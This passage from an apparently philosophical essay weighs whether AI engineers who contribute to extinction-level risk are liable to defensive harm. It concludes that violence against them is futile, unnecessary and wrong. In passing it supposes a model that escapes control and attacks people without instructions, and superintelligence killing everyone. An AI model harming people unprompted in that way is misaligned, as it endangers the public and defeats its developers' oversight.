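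The people exposed to the risk also have little chance to avoid it. Kauppinen borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which someone is harmed while hazardous material is being moved to a safe place. The victim may have no complaint if he had ample warning and a real opportunity to keep clear. The AI companies' warnings do not give the public this opportunity, because people have nowhere safe to go. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments prevent its creation. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that moving to a city without data centres would protect nobody, since a superintelligence in another country would be just as deadly.

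It is also doubtful that people have accepted the risk. Quong thinks careful driving is justified because its benefits are large and widely shared, and AI's benefits might be larger still if it cures the diseases its developers hope it will. But societies have had a century to decide what they will tolerate from drivers, and they have only begun to debate AI. In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. In their complaint, they cite cyberattacks and the companies' own statements that the technology might one day destroy humanity (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Four plaintiffs cannot show that most people refuse the risk, but they do show that a developer should not assume that people accept it. Using a chatbot also does not amount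 to agreeing to the creation of a far more powerful system.

Whether the developer could reasonably have avoided imposing the risk is a separate question. An individual engineer usually could, since she could work on something else, and her sacrifice would be much smaller than that of Burri's driver who finds walking painful. But Kauppinen also considers how avoiding the risk would affect other people. He thinks that a driver is fully excused if hers is the only vehicle that can get a heart attack victim to hospital in time. In his September essay, Amodei similarly claims that if AI companies refused to build the technology, humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would control it.

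The prospect of cures may be a good reason for a company or a country to continue developing AI. It is a much weaker excuse for one engineer, because if she quit, somebody else would take her job and the cures would arrive at about the same time. A safety researcher might have a better excuse, if she would do the job more carefully than her replacement.

### Whether the work is permissible on the evidence

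Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to drive a well-maintained car to the cinema, but well-informed people looking at much the same evidence disagree about whether it is wrong to build more powerful AI. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the contrary view of the AI Futures Project, which thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. The American lead over China is not nearly that long, so the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. The group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

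If the group is right about what the evidence supports, continuing may be impermissible on the evidence. If it is, a developer who continues is not a minimally responsible agent in the philosophical sense, even if she tests her models very carefully. She might still be blameless, since a person can weigh difficult evidence badly without being at fault.

The developer knows that some people who have studied the question closely think her work is far too dangerous, whereas no such group is trying to stop the driver from going to the cinema. This disagreement is part of her evidence and gives her a reason to examine her assumptions, especially when her salary depends on them. But disagreement alone cannot make her work wrong, because then any determined group of critics could make an activity impermissible merely by objecting to it.

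### One employee's part in the danger

The driver's own car is about to hit the pedestrian, whereas an AI engineer contributes to a model that many other people work on. Managers decide whether to release it, customers decide how to use it, and a great deal has to go wrong before anyone dies.

Some philosophers think that only a person who poses a direct threat can be liable to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an apparent counterexample in which one person makes arrows, a second dips them in poison, and a third shoots them at a victim. The first two seem as bad as the archer. Defenders of the restriction can answer that it does not protect people who work with the attacker. An engineer whose model a criminal misuses is not working with the criminal, and would stop him if she could.

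Others hold that people who contribute indirectly can be liable, but only under more demanding conditions, because enabling a harm is easier to justify than doing it. Suppose a villain will kill you unless you shoot an innocent person. Now suppose instead that his gun is in a safe, and he will kill you unless you tell him the code, knowing that he will then shoot the innocent person himself. Many people see a significant moral difference between firing the gun and giving up the code.

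If it matters whether harm comes about through another responsible person's actions, developers are better protected against complaints about misuse than against complaints about loss of control. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is such a person. But nobody plays that role when a model attacks somebody without instructions, so the developer's position is closer to that of a dog owner whose dog bolts.

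Making only a small contribution may not fully protect an employee from liability, since it does not seem to protect the helpers in the bathtub case. But those helpers know they are taking part in a murder. Bazargan has also argued that people who join a common project can be liable for what the others do, even if their own part has no effect. His example is a lookout who falls asleep during a bank robbery in which the gang threatens to kill a witness. An employee of an AI company also intends to play her part in a common project, but that project is to build a useful product, which is lawful and may well harm nobody. If joining it were enough to make her liable, the company's accountants and cooks would be liable too.

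### The result under each account

The table shows how the main accounts would probably treat a developer whose work contributed to a real, unjust threat to people's lives. It covers only her responsibility and causal role. An answer of "perhaps" does not mean anyone may harm her, because force would also have to be necessary and proportionate.

| Account | Is a sincere and careful developer a candidate for liability? | Is a sincere but negligent one? |
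|---|---|---|
| Causal account (Thomson) | Apparently not, since she will not herself kill anyone | Apparently not, since fault makes no difference |
| Responsibility account (Otsuka, McMahan) | Perhaps, if her part is not too remote | More plausibly, since she is more responsible |
| Bearing the costs of one's own risks (Frowe) | Perhaps, if she imposes the risk for her own benefit | More plausibly |
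| Complex account (Bazargan) | Perhaps, in proportion to her share of responsibility | Perhaps, to a greater harm |
| Moral status account (Quong) | No, if the practice is justified to everyone it endangers; otherwise perhaps | Perhaps, since only careful work could be justified in this way |
| Culpability account (Ferzan) | No | Not on Ferzan's 2012 conditions, which require at least recklessness |

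Applying the responsibility account to AI developers goes further than anything Otsuka has claimed. His 1994 argument relied on the shooter's rational control over something very dangerous, and an engineer has no such control over what a finished model does when other people use it. Otsuka also left open whether an agent must have had a reasonable alternative, and he does not discuss people who contribute to a danger through a large company.

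McMahan's explanation of the driver's liability does not easily apply to AI developers either. It depends on the harm being indivisible, whereas companies, investors and customers can share the burdens of making AI safer, such as delays, audits and insurance. On McMahan's view, a developer who is slightly responsible should then bear only a small share of those burdens.

Bazargan's formula has trouble with very large numbers of victims. If the threatened harm is the death of everyone on earth, even the electrician who wired the data centre would be liable to be killed, because the tiniest share of responsibility is enough. The formula was presumably not meant for catastrophes to which huge numbers of people contribute. Bazargan's account also limits liability to what is necessary to stop the threat, so if harming the electrician would not stop it, he is not liable to any harm.

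The accounts apply more naturally to compensation. In a November essay quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", and that courts should apportion responsibility by fault. This is the legal counterpart of the culpability account. Someone who agrees with McMahan about the driver should probably want a stricter rule, under which a company pays for the damage its models do even if it took every precaution. Such a rule would make the people who profit from the risk pay for it, though no payment can compensate the dead, and a company could not pay for a global catastrophe.

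### Why liability would not permit violence

Even if one of these accounts made a developer liable to some harm, that would not justify violence against her, because defensive force has to avert a threat and harming her would not avert this one.

The pedestrian in the philosophers' example can save his life by stopping one car, but nobody could avert the danger from AI by stopping one developer. Yudkowsky thinks this danger is about as great as a danger can be, but he argues in his essay that impeding one executive, researcher or company would not change where AI is heading. A laboratory would replace a leader who tried to shut it down. If one company closed, others would buy the chips it would have used, and if one researcher did not make a discovery, another would make it a few months later. He adds that stopping 5% of the research would only delay the outcome slightly, rather than save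 5% of the people.

Developers sometimes point out that others would replace them. This is a poor excuse for doing something wrong, as the case of the helpers at the bathtub shows, but it is a strong reason to think that violence against a developer would achieve nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone has already given his victim a fatal dose of poison with no antidote, so killing him cannot save her. McMahan thinks a person is liable only to harm that is necessary to avert a threat, so on his view the poisoner is not liable to be killed. Frowe agrees that he is not liable, because she thinks the harm must at least be a means of averting the threat. Other philosophers say he remains liable because of what he has done, but they can still hold that killing him is wrong because it is pointless. If it is wrong to kill a deliberate murderer when this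 would save nobody, it is certainly wrong to kill a developer who means no harm.

Some philosophers defend futile resistance. In their standard example, a man surrounded by killers shoots one or two of them, although he knows that the rest will still kill him. Daniel Statman argues that the man is defending his honour, and Jessica Flanigan argues that he is protesting against the wrong. Neither argument supports killing AI developers who act in good faith, because the man's attackers are culpably trying to murder him and he has no other way to resist them. Someone who fears AI is not facing a murderer, and can protest in public, publish objections, go to court and vote.

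These options also make violence unnecessary. Necessity requires a defender to compare the available means, including how likely each is to succeed, and lawful action is both less harmful and more promising. The nonprofits' suit is before a court. Swenson reports that the technology is not yet regulated by federal law, but that this may change now that Democrats, who stress the need for regulation, have won control of Congress. At least one company that a law would restrict is asking for one. Yudkowsky notes that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often than violent ones, which lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. An attack would therefore probably damage the efforts most likely to reduce the risk.

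The pedestrian can see the car coming towards him, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, when it would happen, or whose model would be involved. A given developer may be working on something that never hurts anyone, or on making models safer. If so, she poses no unjust threat and has lost no rights on any of the accounts. Someone who attacked her because of a forecast would be making the mistaken resident's error with much less excuse, since the resident believed that a murderer was at her door and had no time to find out more. On Otsuka's view the resident loses her right to life, so his argument would count against the attacker and in the developer's favour.

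### Whether enormous stakes supply a lesser-evil justification

Someone might set aside liability and argue that harming one developer would be the lesser evil if it prevented the deaths of billions.

The argument assumes that harming the developer would prevent those deaths. In the trolley case, the onlooker knows that turning the trolley will save the five. If the points were broken, so that the trolley would kill the workman and then the five, the onlooker would have no justification for turning it. This would be true even with five thousand people on the track, because larger stakes make it more important to prevent a disaster but don't make a useless act more effective.

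A more careful version of the argument is that violence would almost certainly fail, but even a tiny chance of success, multiplied by billions of lives, is worth more than one person's life. Kauppinen's remark about nuclear meltdowns does not support this. He thinks a minute chance of an enormous harm is worth taking seriously, but he is explaining why people who impose such a risk can be responsible for it. That gives them a reason to take precautions but does not permit others to harm them on the chance that it might help.

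The multiplication also leaves out the chance that violence would make a catastrophe more likely. Violence could discredit campaigners for regulation, make companies more secretive, or put less careful people in charge. Nobody can say that these effects are less probable than the good effect, and their probabilities have to be multiplied by the same billions of lives. The calculation therefore gives no reason to think that violence would do more good than harm.

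This reasoning would also justify too much, because anyone could gain permission to attack others by making an extreme enough forecast, and nobody would be protected. Some people believe that AI will soon cure most major diseases, and that millions of people will die for every year of delay. They could claim that they were permitted to attack legislators who wanted to slow AI down.

Even if violence had some chance of helping, a lesser-evil justification would not apply while there was a better way to prevent the harm. Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty to supervise the specialised chips, with states enforcing it as a last resort. He accepts that this involves force, but argues that people can predict and avoid the force of law, unlike individual violence. Under a law, developers would also know in advance what is forbidden and what will happen if they do it. The conscientious driver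 had no such warning, which is one of Burri's reasons for doubting that killing the driver is permissible.
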